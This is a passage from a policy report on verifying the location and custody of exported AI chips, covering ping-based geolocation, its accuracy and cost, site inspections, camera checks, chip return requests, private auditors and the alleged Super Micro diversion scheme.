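| Johor | Hainan, about 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan, about 800 km | 8 ms | 5 ms |
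| Hanoi | Guangxi, about 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |
| Hsinchu, Taiwan | Fujian, about 130 km | 1.3 ms | 0.9 ms |

In Hsinchu, the test depends on a difference of about 1 ms. A firewall, a roundabout cable route or a small variation in signing time can add that much delay to the response from a chip that really is there. More landmarks would shorten the cable routes, but the difference would stay small because the Taiwan Strait is only 130 km wide. For sites like this, BIS would need inspections or some other evidence.

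Much of the known smuggling has gone through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where this method has comfortable margins. C4ADS also traced Nvidia chips in transit through Vietnam, where Hanoi is a harder case. Avellar and Grunewald's "high" rating for the method therefore seems about right for Johor but too generous for Hanoi.

### Running a check

The chip maker first has to place the landmarks, which can be ordinary servers rented from cloud companies, as long as it can confirm where they are. The outline recommends putting them in countries that legally import many AI chips, and more densely near the borders of restricted countries. The landmarks should connect directly to the internet providers that the data centers use, because some cloud companies carry traffic over private networks that add delay.

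The next step is calibration. The physical limit is loose because real signals rarely travel in a straight line at full speed. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani et al., 2024) found that a delay of 30 ms could correspond to a distance of anywhere from about 400 to 1,500 km, while the physical limit would allow 3,000 km. To get a tighter limit, the landmarks ping each other. Their locations are known, so each measurement pairs a delay with a true distance. In *BFT-PoLoc*, the new limit is a curve along the largest distance observed for each delay. If no landmark more than 1,500 km away has ever answered in 30 ms, the system assumes that a chip that answers in 30 ms is also within 1,500 km.

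Calibration makes the estimate more precise but easier to cheat. A private leased fiber line avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet, so a chip 1,000 km away could respond as quickly as the curve predicts for 500 km. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper from an advocacy group and a company that sells location software, says it is physically impossible to make a chip appear closer than it is. This is true of the physical limit but not of a calibrated one. About 5% of the measured connections lie above the outline's version of the curve, so even some ordinary connections are faster than it predicts.

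The physical limit has the opposite weakness, because honest chips often fail it. Based on experiments with real ping times, IAPS thinks they could fail in more than half of cases under the strictest version, which assumes signals travel at the full speed of light. How often they fail depends on the distance to be ruled out. In Johor, that distance is large enough for a verifier to use the physical limit, which no private cable can beat. In Hanoi, a verifier would have to use a calibrated limit and accept that a well-equipped evader could get around it.

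The chip's owner also has to let the messages through. Data center firewalls usually block pings from outside, so in the outline the chip opens the connection, through its server, to a landmark whose address the owner has been given. The chip proves its identity with its built-in key. The first landmark then passes the chip's address to other landmarks within range of the declared site, and each opens its own secure connection to the chip.

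Each landmark pings the chip many times, typically 20, and keeps only the shortest time. Congestion can only add delay, so the shortest time is the most accurate. If five answers take 3.4, 9.8, 3.0, 4.6 and 3.1 ms, the landmark uses 3.0 ms. The average, almost 4.8 ms, would put the limit on the chip's distance at nearly 480 km instead of 300 km.

One nearby landmark can be enough to rule out China. Several together can show roughly where the chip is, because it must lie inside every landmark's circle. Sheng and colleagues calculate how far the chip could be from its declared site in each direction. If a landmark is *a* km from the declared site and its timing puts the chip at most *d* km from the landmark, then the chip can be at most *r* km from the site in a given direction:

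*r* = √(*d*² − *a*² sin² *θ*) − *a* cos *θ*

Here *θ* is the angle between that direction and a line from the landmark through the site. For a site 25 km from the Singapore landmark and a limit of 300 km, the chip could be up to 275 km from the site in the direction away from the landmark (*θ* = 0°), or up to 325 km in the opposite direction (*θ* = 180°). For each direction, the system takes the smallest distance that any landmark gives. It reports the largest of these distances as the uncertainty. Landmarks on different sides of a site therefore reduce the uncertainty much more than several in the same city.

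If some landmarks might report false measurements, the system can ignore the smallest values in each direction. For example, if it assumes that up to two of 20 landmarks are compromised, it would drop the two smallest values in each direction. This makes the result safer but less precise.

Finally, the landmarks repeat the measurement over hours or days, and the outline would flag a chip only if it keeps failing. If 5% of compliant chips failed each day by chance, only about one in 8,000 would fail three days in a row. But many failures won't be random, and repetition won't help with those. For example, chips in a data center whose internet provider routes traffic through a distant city will fail every day.

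### What the experiments measured

Most of the published evidence comes from ordinary internet hosts, not GPUs. An AI chip's reply also has to be signed and pass through the chip's driver, the server's main processor and usually a company firewall. The figures for ordinary hosts don't show how much delay these steps add or how much that delay varies.

VerLoc, which Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz published in 2022, lets computers in a decentralized network check each other's locations. It converts delays into distances. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how it then searches for the location that best fits all of them. According to the implementation outline, VerLoc located computers in Europe with a median error under 100 km, using 80 landmarks sampled from a network of 3,500 nodes.

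Supporters of location verification use similar figures. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, gives a median error of about 60 miles and describes this as precise enough to identify the country almost perfectly. That figure doesn't support the claim, because half the errors are larger and the median doesn't show how much larger. Europe also has unusually dense and direct internet connections, so the same number of landmarks may give less accurate estimates in Southeast Asia.

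BFT-PoLoc gives a better idea of the larger errors. Sheng and colleagues tried to verify the locations of 450 small devices in the United States that are part of RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network for measuring the internet. They used 22 or 37 landmarks on rented cloud servers, and then 450 other landmarks from RIPE Atlas. The devices couldn't run the BFT-PoLoc software, so they answered ordinary pings without signing anything.

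| Landmarks | Honest devices placed within 100 km | Honest devices placed within 1,000 km | Honest devices wrongly flagged at a 1,000 km cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | about 20% | about 80% | 20% |
| 37 | about 25% | about 85% | 15% |
| 450 | about 45% | about 95% | 5% |

Another test used false claims that 206 devices in Mexico, Canada, Puerto Rico and Cuba were in the continental United States. The uncertainty exceeded 1,000 km for every false claim, so the 1,000 km cutoff caught them all. With 450 landmarks, raising the cutoff to 1,500 km reduced false alarms to 2% but let a tenth of the false claims through.

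In the same experiment, with 450 landmarks, about 67% of honest devices came within 1,000 km using the physical limit for fiber, compared with 95% using the calibrated curve. A verifier who used the physical limit with that cutoff would have flagged about a third of the honest devices.

A virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through a server elsewhere, made false location claims easier to detect because the detour added delay. Sheng and colleagues tested this with eight devices in Europe and South America that used VPN servers in Virginia and Texas. Compromised landmarks were a bigger problem. When the researchers allowed for 2% of the landmarks being dishonest, the error rate rose from 5% to 12%.

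Much less is known about how well network delay can locate real AI chips. The rudimentary check that developers demonstrated on the H100 used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, according to Transformer. Advocates often cite it. For example, CAIS Action Fund, which lobbies for location verification, cites the existence of H100 prototypes as evidence that the technology is feasible. That conclusion is fair, but no detailed design, measured accuracy or false-alarm rate for the prototype appears to be public, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the check would work on thousands of chips.

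*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) reports the most detailed test on machines with AI chips. Alpay and Alpay rented servers as ordinary cloud customers and had RIPE Atlas probes around the world time connections to the servers. For a server with a B200, 169 probes responded. They discarded one probe because its time was impossibly short for its registered location, which was probably recorded wrongly. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data center. For a server with an older V100, 167 probes placed it within 270 km. In both cases the test rejected all 11 false locations they tried.

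The difference was mainly due to how close the nearest useful probe was. One probe got an answer from the B200 server in 0.79 ms, which means the server was within 79 km of it. The closest useful probe for the V100 could only place it within 298 km. In another test with just 30 responding landmarks, the tightest limit was 3,168 km, and the method couldn't tell Sofia, where the server was supposed to be, from Reykjavik.

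These are good results for locating a server, but the probes timed replies from an open network port on the host, not from the GPU. Alpay and Alpay try to tie the location to the chip with a fingerprint, a map of small differences in how quickly different parts of the GPU reach its memory. They argue that an evader couldn't relay answers because another chip couldn't reproduce the fingerprint. This argument seems too strong, because the timed reply didn't contain the fingerprint. A server near the probes could have answered them while a GPU elsewhere produced the fingerprint.

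Fingerprints may still be useful against stolen keys. Tee and Happel propose using them in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* because someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key. In small tests, their method recognized previously fingerprinted chips with up to 100% accuracy. Neither project has shown that its method could distinguish hundreds of thousands of chips of the same model.

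Nvidia has probably done the most relevant measurements. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which summarizes a Reuters report, says the company's software can indicate which country a processor is in about as accurately as other internet location services. A verifier would need error rates, which Nvidia hasn't published.

### Why not use GPS or the internet address?

GPS is far more precise than network timing, and looking up an internet (IP) address is far easier, but both are much easier to fake.

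| Method | Typical precision | Main weakness | Extra equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | About 3 to 100 meters | Weak signals indoors; cheap to fake | Receiver and antenna |
| IP-address lookup | Varies; often enough to name a country | Shows the address of a VPN or proxy instead of the chip's | None |
| Network delay | About 10 to 1,000 km | Depends on nearby landmarks and a fast, signed answer | Landmark servers |

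A GPS receiver calculates its own position from satellite signals and reports it. The satellites are so far away that a small transmitter next to the receiver can drown out their signals with false ones. Civilian GPS signals aren't signed, so the receiver can't distinguish them from the false ones. IAPS cites researchers who built a working attack for about $200, and others who steered a yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. GPS signals also don't pass reliably through the walls of a data center.

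Galileo, the European satellite system, now offers signed signals, which are harder to fake. The outline suggests using them at sites near a border, where network timing works badly. The data center would have to install an antenna, probably on the roof. The signal would show only where the antenna is, and the owner could connect the antenna to a server somewhere else. An inspector would have to check the installation, and the system would need a way to detect if anyone moved the antenna.

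IP-address lookup searches a database for the place where an internet provider uses a given address. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an expired IETF draft for an internet standard, notes that a VPN or proxy can easily defeat it. An address in Shenzhen is still a good reason to investigate, because someone hiding a smuggled chip would have no reason to fake an address there.

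According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, companies already time pings to check that data stays in the country where the law requires it, and the difficulty is knowing whether the pings are genuine. Those customers mostly worry about a cloud company cutting corners, but a chip smuggler has much more to gain from cheating than a cloud company does.

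### What it would cost

In September 2026, Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for developing the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The second range matches an IAPS estimate that Transformer reported earlier, of 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each:

100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million
500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million

The 2024 IAPS study gave a more optimistic estimate, that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. This estimate assumes that each server costs $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At the top of those ranges, 36 landmarks would cost about $810,000 over three years.

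The two estimates differ partly because they are for different systems. A few dozen landmarks might be enough to show that chips in Johor or Sydney aren't in China, but locating chips to within 100 km almost anywhere would take hundreds. Sheng and colleagues used 450 in and around the United States alone, but reached that precision for fewer than half the devices.

Even $12.5 million a year is little for this industry. That would buy about 42 eight-chip servers if each sells for $300,000. But the estimates leave out the staff needed to investigate failed checks, who could cost more than the landmarks if there are many false alarms.

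### What has to be built

Estimates of how long this would take also vary. Transformer reported an IAPS estimate that location tracking could be implemented in existing chips in as little as six months. Scher and Thiergart considered ping-based tracking highly feasible but expected it to take two to four years. Their estimate was for agreements between rival states, which need a more secure system than catching resellers does. A basic version for newer Nvidia chips seems realistic within a year if Nvidia cooperates.

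Most of the engineering is in the firmware. The chip has to answer a timed challenge quickly and consistently, and keep the secret it uses to answer where the main processor can't access it. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia. He may be right about the coding, but Nvidia would also have to test the update on each chip model and persuade customers to install it. BIS should ask for each model's shortest and longest response times before setting any limits.

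Southeast Asia is the next region that needs landmarks. A well-connected landmark in Singapore may be of little use for locating a data center in Penang or on an Indonesian island if the local provider sends its traffic by a long route. Providers in regions with less developed networks may route even domestic traffic through another country. Before choosing sites, the operator could rent servers in Kuala Lumpur, Bangkok, Jakarta and other likely cities for a month and measure the delays to data centers that inspectors have already visited. This would cost a few thousand dollars and could start immediately.

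Some clusters have no internet connection, often for good security reasons. An owner could allow outgoing traffic to a short list of landmarks and block everything else, which most companies could probably accept. For clusters that must stay offline, an auditor could bring a portable landmark into the building and time the chips' responses there. This amounts to an inspection and loses the advantage of daily remote checks.

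A smuggled chip will usually go offline, so location checks based on network delay need the same registry as attestation and the same deadline for explaining why a chip has stopped responding.

Timing helps most against relaying. If a server in Johor forwards each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the detour adds at least 26 ms through fiber, or 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the answer arrives after the 13 ms limit. But if someone has extracted the chip's key, a small computer in Johor can answer for the chip and pass the check.

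*Proof of Cloud* (2025) instead has a cloud company vouch that a protected machine is running on hardware in its data center. This assumes the company has more to lose from cheating than it could gain. That assumption is reasonable for Google, whose cloud was used for the prototype, but not for a shell company that runs its own data center in Johor.

The landmarks must also be trustworthy, because one that reports false times can make a chip seem close. IAPS cites research in which control of a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated location by about 700 km. The operator can reduce this risk by keeping landmarks out of restricted countries and out of buildings that the chip owners control, and by renting them from several companies. GeoComply also recommends that landmarks regularly ping one another to detect any that have been moved or altered. In a place like Johor, where a single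 landmark could clear a chip, requiring confirmation from at least two independent landmarks would be an inexpensive precaution.

Nobody has published a false-alarm rate for AI chips, and this may be the most important missing number. If 1,000 out of 100,000 chips had been diverted and the test flagged all of them, BFT-PoLoc's 5% false-alarm rate would mean that about 5,000 chips in the right place were flagged too. Only about one in six flagged chips would then have been diverted.

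This might be easier to manage than it sounds, because chips in the same building share a network connection and will tend to pass or fail together. Malaysia has 55 operating data centers, so if 5% of them failed, BIS would have about three sites to investigate. The rate in Johor could also be much lower than 5%, because the limit there leaves such a wide margin.

Nvidia could measure the error rates of a network-delay check within weeks, because it runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs in its own cloud service and knows where they are. Every hour for a month, it could time signed responses from a sample of each GPU model under normal customer workloads and count how many exceed the delay limit. To measure how many false location claims get through, it could register some of the chips at the wrong sites without telling the people who run the check.

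## Inspections, video checks and return requests

When a chip fails its delay check or never comes online, someone has to look for it in person. Inspections need no new firmware and work on any chip model, including the older Hopper chips that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence can't attest. Scher and Thiergart think inspections could start immediately, as long as the data centers let inspectors in.

### A visit, step by step

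Suppose BIS sends two inspectors to the Johor data center whose owner bought 10,000 H100s, eight to a server. The steps below mostly follow Avellar and Grunewald, who suggest reading serial numbers to screen chips quickly, and attesting a running chip to confirm.

1. Before the visit, the owner sends the license, the end-use statement, the receiving logs, an inventory with serial numbers and a map of the racks. The owner also names everyone who will accompany the inspectors.
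2. At the door, the inspectors check those people's identity documents against the names.
3. The inspectors draw a random sample from a list they brought with them, and the staff lead them to each chip.
4. They compare the serial numbers with the list and look for stickers that someone has peeled off and reattached.
5. They check that the server runs, disconnect it from every network and challenge its chips from their own laptop. An H100 server has to restart in confidential-computing mode for this.
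6. They take photographs stamped with the time and place, and save the chips' signed answers. The signed answers are better evidence, because a location stamp is easy to fake.
7. They write up every discrepancy, ask the owner to explain it and check the explanation with someone else, such as the manufacturer.

A single missing chip can be hard to interpret. If inspectors check 59 chips and can't find one of them, the best guess is that about 170 of the 10,000 are missing, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from a handful to about 900. The sensible next step is to do a full count before BIS accuses anyone.

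### How many chips to check

The formula for sampling shipping records works for racks too. If a share *f* of the chips is missing, a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip takes a sample of *n* chips, where:

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

The last column of the table assumes that each check takes ten minutes.

| Share missing | Missing from 10,000 | Sample needed | Inspector-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
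| 10% | 1,000 | 29 | 5 |
| 5% | 500 | 59 | 10 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | 50 |

The sample size hardly depends on the size of the site. An inspector needs about 59 checks to detect a 5% loss whether the site holds 10,000 chips or 100,000, so inspections cost much less per chip at large sites.

The inspectors can improve their chance of finding a missing chip in the same visit by checking all eight chips in each server they open. Suppose a thief has taken one chip from each of 100 servers, so that 1% of the chips are gone but 8% of the 1,250 servers are missing one. A sample of 59 single chips has about a 45% chance of including a missing one. Checking 59 whole servers raises that to about 99%. If the thief took whole servers instead, this method does no worse than sampling single chips.

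The list of serial numbers that inspectors sample from has to come from someone other than the owner, such as the seller or a chip registry. An owner who has sold 500 chips can leave them off his own inventory, and no sample from that inventory will include them. Inspectors should also pick some occupied rack positions and look up the serial numbers they find there in the list, which can reveal servers borrowed from another company for the day. If the owner has several sites nearby, inspectors should visit them at the same time so that he can't truck the same servers from one to the next.

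The sample has to stay secret until the visit. An owner who learns a week ahead which 59 chips the inspectors want to see can get those chips back from whoever bought them, or prepare 59 good fakes. Inspectors can prevent this most easily by drawing the sample after they arrive. An owner who can refuse to show some of the chips has nearly the same advantage, so it mattered that Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's inspections.

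These sample sizes also assume that an inspector who looks at a fake will recognize it. If she recognizes only a share *q* of the fakes, her chance of finding a problem is:

1 − (1 − *f* × *q*)ⁿ

If she misses half the fakes, she needs 119 checks instead of 59 to detect a 5% loss. If she misses all of them, *q* is zero and no number of checks will detect the loss.

### The Super Micro case

Prosecutors describe such an attempt to fool inspectors in their case against three men linked to the California server maker Super Micro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarizes the indictment, which a court unsealed in March 2026. The defendants are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun,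 an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

According to the indictment, Liaw and Chang had executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers containing B200, H100 and H200 chips as if for the company's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

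Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. News reports often wrongly give that figure as the value of the smuggled goods. The Justice Department gives a value for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth went to China.

Super Micro's compliance team became suspicious, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarizes the indictment. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor, worked with Company-1 to control what auditors could see, and helped produce false leases to show that Company-1 had enough data center space. For $2.5 billion, a buyer could get more than 8,000 servers at $300,000 each, and they would need about 80 megawatts of power. Few buildings in the region can supply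 that much, so a call to the supposed landlord or the electricity company might have exposed the leases as false.

The alleged conspirators also set out thousands of dummy servers (non-working replicas of Super Micro's machines) and showed them to the company's own auditors at a rented warehouse in August 2025. Before the Commerce Department came to inspect in December, Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked some of the same dummies, used a hair dryer to remove and reattach labels and serial number stickers, and put them back in Super Micro boxes. During the visit, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Avellar and Grunewald add that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

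Turning the servers on would have exposed the deception without attestation, because the replicas didn't work. Most of the other steps would have been less reliable. Random sampling doesn't help when every box carries a plausible sticker. A surprise visit might have caught Sun with the hair dryer, but someone could have prepared the dummies months earlier. Checking identities could have revealed the false legal assistant without showing that the servers were fake.

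If a warehouse doesn't have suitable power for an eight-chip server, the inspector should choose a few boxes, have them taken to a place that does, and stay with them throughout. A more careful smuggler might build dummies that light up and report false serial numbers, and detecting those would require attestation.

On October 8, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims about them remain allegations. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). His lawyer had argued that a grand jury subpoena to Super Micro could produce documents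 relevant to his defense.

Super Micro is not a defendant. In August its board said an investigation had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme, though the company had dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the alleged scheme was already running by then, according to dates in the court records. Even if 5% of the company's export transactions had been fraudulent, a random sample of 11 would have had only a 43% chance of including one, and the reviewers would still have had to recognize that its papers were forged.

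### Watching by camera

Surveillance cameras in the warehouse recorded Sun and the other broker preparing the dummies. The footage became evidence in the criminal case, but BIS could have prevented the deception if someone there had been watching.

Avellar and Grunewald propose two kinds of video check and rate both "medium". Fixed cameras can monitor a data center continuously. In a live walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building while an auditor chooses the route and which racks to open. A walkthrough needs almost no equipment and could start within weeks, so it suits small sites and quick follow-ups on questions from other checks.

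Fixed cameras are most useful after inspectors have established which chips a server contains. Cameras can't show what is inside the server, but they can show whether anyone has carried it away. An eight-chip server is too heavy to carry out discreetly, so cameras on the doors and loading dock would probably catch its removal. They would be much less likely to catch a technician leaving with a single chip in a backpack.

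Nuclear inspectors have used cameras in this way for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) watches nuclear material between visits with cameras in tamper-evident containers. In Iraq, UN weapons inspectors installed remote-controlled cameras at missile engine test stands. The IAEA's cameras aren't for sale, but Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model from Axis with a security chip and digital certificates. They couldn't confirm that it stamps its video with the time and location.

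A certificate of this kind lets the auditor check which camera the video came from. Avellar and Grunewald also want each camera to be in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with one appears on video. But a genuine camera can film a screen or dummy servers, and its certificate will still be valid.

The owner could also replace the live picture with synthetic video of a full hall, which AI can now generate in real time. To make this harder, the auditor can give unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code, opening a particular rack or walking back to one from earlier in the tour. Holding up a code is probably the easiest to fake, because the software only has to add a few characters to the picture. Returning to an earlier rack is harder, since every cable has to be where it was before. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors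 have used to detect movement around guarded items. An evader would then have to fool two kinds of sensor at once.

If chips can attest, an auditor on a video call can check that the chips answering her are in the server she sees. She picks a server on camera, gets a signed answer from the chips said to be in it, asks the employee to unplug it and challenges the chips again. If they still answer, they aren't in that server. An accomplice in Shenzhen could watch the call and unplug the real server at the same moment, so she should repeat the test with several servers in quick succession. This would also expose dummy hardware, which is a cheaper way to fool a video auditor than synthetic video.

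The IAEA's experience in Iraq also shows that cameras and inspections can miss undeclared sites. In the 1980s its inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and failed to detect a secret weapons program. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a country. Similarly, BIS could find nothing wrong at the declared data center in Johor and still not know about an undeclared warehouse in Penang.

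### Asking for chips back

BIS could also require owners to send in chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random from a chip registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine each chip and return it. An owner who failed to deliver would face an investigation or a visit.

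The short deadline is meant to show that the chip was already in the country, but a smuggler might manage to fly one chip back in time. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, and an H100 fits in a suitcase. A smuggler would struggle to return 20 at once. Avellar and Grunewald would require a known courier such as FedEx or DHL. BIS should also require the courier to collect the chip at the authorized site, so that the pickup scan records where the shipment started.

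Avellar and Grunewald argue that removing chips is little trouble for owners, who already replace broken ones. They also argue that return requests would add only a small fraction to this work, which is true only if BIS asks for very few chips. At the 0.45% yearly rate in the study of 1,056 chips, the Johor data center would replace about 45 chips a year. Five return requests would add about a tenth to that, but would have only a 23% chance of revealing that 5% of the chips were gone. For a 95% chance, BIS would have to request 59 chips, which would more than double the number of removals. Removing a chip could also put the other seven in its server out of use until it was returned. BIS could lend replacements, but it would need a stock of every common model in every region.

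Return requests work much better against a broker who has resold all its chips, because a single request is enough to detect the resale. A shell company that has disappeared won't answer, so BIS would know within two days instead of at the next inspection.

Return requests don't suit rack-scale systems. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, holds 72 Blackwell chips in 18 trays of four. The chips share circuit boards with the main processors, and cooling liquid runs through the trays, so a technician can't easily remove a single chip. The owner would have to shut down a tray, disconnect it from the cooling system and ship all four chips together, and might have to interrupt a job running on the rest of the rack. A tray is also heavy and fragile, so shipping it to confirm a chip's location could damage expensive hardware.

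Blackwell chips can attest through Fleet Intelligence, so operators can usually prove the identities of the chips in a rack without removing them. Hopper chips can't attest this way, but many are on removable cards or modules. BIS should therefore use return requests mainly for Hopper chips, and attestation with occasional visits for racks.

| Check | What it shows | Easiest way to cheat | Best use |
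|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cameras | Nobody has removed a server since the last visit | Carry out single chips | Large sites between inspections |
| Live walkthrough | The site exists and seems to hold the right machines | Dummy servers | Quick follow-up to a warning sign |
| Return request | The owner can produce a particular chip at short notice | Fly the chip back in time | Loose Hopper chips held by small buyers |

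Whoever receives a returned chip has to test it as well as read its label, because an owner could send a replica or move the right serial number onto another chip. To test a chip properly, an embassy needs secure storage, trained staff and a compatible server to run it in. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore begin with a few posts in high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### BIS's capacity to inspect

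BIS calls its inspections abroad end-use checks. It examines the buyer in a pre-license check before the goods leave, and looks for the goods afterward in a post-shipment verification, like the one in the Super Micro case. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) reports that specialists pick high-risk shipments for post-shipment verification using shipping records, license files and intelligence reports, then notify export control officers of the checks they need to carry out.

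BIS does about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all the goods it controls (Grunewald, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*), and probably very few of them are routine checks on AI chips. The table shows the agency's resources. The enforcement figures come from the July testimony to Congress of Kessler, the head of BIS (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026), and the totals for the whole agency come from Mondaq.

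| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed abroad | 25 | 65 |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Budget of the whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |

If the 25 officials abroad did all 1,500 checks themselves, each would do 60 a year, or a little more than one a week. Axios (2025) reported only 12 overseas export control officers in June 2025, so the number has grown. Grunewald and the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* both describe a single officer responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia, though that may have changed with the recent growth. Still, Kessler told Congress that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle.

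Checking the AI chips in known data centers would take fewer people than these figures suggest. Sending two inspectors to each of Malaysia's 55 operating data centers for a day, four times a year, would take 440 working days, and not all of those sites hold controlled chips. Allowing the same amount of time again for travel, preparation and reports brings the total to about four full-time jobs. The 40 extra officials that BIS wants to send abroad could easily do this if it were their only job, but they would also have to check machine tools, aircraft parts and other goods on the control list.

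More staff won't help much if BIS visits the wrong places or doesn't act on what it finds. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined BIS's efforts to detect violations of the Russia and Belarus controls in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. It found weaknesses in how BIS chose high-risk shipments, documented the results and completed enforcement actions. BIS agreed with four of the audit's six recommendations. Those checks are several years old and did not focus on AI chips, but chip inspections would depend on the same process.

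### Paying private inspectors

Accredited auditors could do much of this work instead. In Grunewald's proposal, companies that import certain goods would have to hire a private inspection firm, and BIS would accredit the firm, approve its audit plan and penalize it for not carrying out the plan. The firms could be accountants such as the Big Four, inspection companies such as SGS or Bureau Veritas, or newcomers. BIS could make an audit a condition of an export license, or create an exception that lets buyers skip the license if an approved auditor monitors the chips. The exception would give honest buyers a reason to want an auditor.

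Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a random chip's diversion within six months, if auditors visit larger sites more often. This is plausible on rough arithmetic. If a million chips were spread evenly across sites of 7,000 chips each, there would be about 143 sites. The 420 visits in six months would average nearly three per site, and if auditors picked sites at random, about 5% of sites would get no visit. Auditors would also have to notice missing chips during a visit. Checking a sample of 59 servers would reveal a large diversion, but usually not the loss of a single chip.

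The estimated cost is $2.5 million a year per million chips, or $2.50 per chip, which the importer would pay. At 70 inspections a month, or 840 a year, each visit would cost about $3,000. That seems low for two skilled people who have to prepare, travel, test servers and write a report, though a local firm might manage it. Even at $15,000 a visit, inspections would add less than $13 a year to the cost of a chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, so cost is a smaller obstacle than whether the results can be trusted.

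The importer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds too much may lose customers. Grunewald expects competition to produce cheaper and better inspections, but auditors could also compete by being easy to satisfy. The "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro indictment illustrates this risk. BIS can penalize a firm much more easily for skipping a visit than for making a careless one. A firm with a reputation to protect may still resist pressure from a client. Gerut notes that the accounting firm EY resigned partway through its 2024 audit of Super Micro.

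BIS could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors itself and paying them at fixed rates from a fund that importers pay into. It should also bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they inspect. BIS officers could check the quality of inspections by repeating 5% of them without warning, or 42 visits a year for every million chips. They could also arrange with a cooperative owner to hide a few servers and see whether the auditor notices. Grunewald would also allow manufacturers to act as auditors, which seems unwise because Nvidia would then be inspecting its own customers.

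Grunewald thinks that three BIS employees could start the program in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it, though he calls these numbers very uncertain. BIS already has some experience with similar work from the Validated End User program.

Access abroad is a harder problem than staffing. A license condition can require the buyer to let an auditor in, and a foreign government may object less to a private firm invited by the owner than to an American official. But the buyer may rent its space from a landlord who never agreed to inspections, so the seller should ask for the landlord's written consent before shipping. If the chips have been resold, the new owner has not agreed to inspections either. Local security or data laws may also restrict what an auditor can photograph or connect to.

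China will probably be the hardest place for inspectors to get access, and BIS may now license H200s for buyers there. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) concluded in June that BIS had not taken adequate action to enforce export controls for China and Hong Kong. The audit examined, among other things, whether BIS carried out post-shipment verifications there on time. For licensed sales to China, BIS should therefore arrange access before the chips leave and require large orders to ship in batches, releasing each batch only after an inspector has found the previous one.

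## Cloud records: who uses the chips, and how much

An inspector could find all 10,000 chips in the Johor data center, working and with the right serial numbers, even if a company in Shenzhen was using most of them. Cloud customers send data and programs to the chips over the internet and get the results back the same way, so nothing passes through customs. To find out who is using the chips, a verifier needs the cloud company's records of its customers and what they rented.

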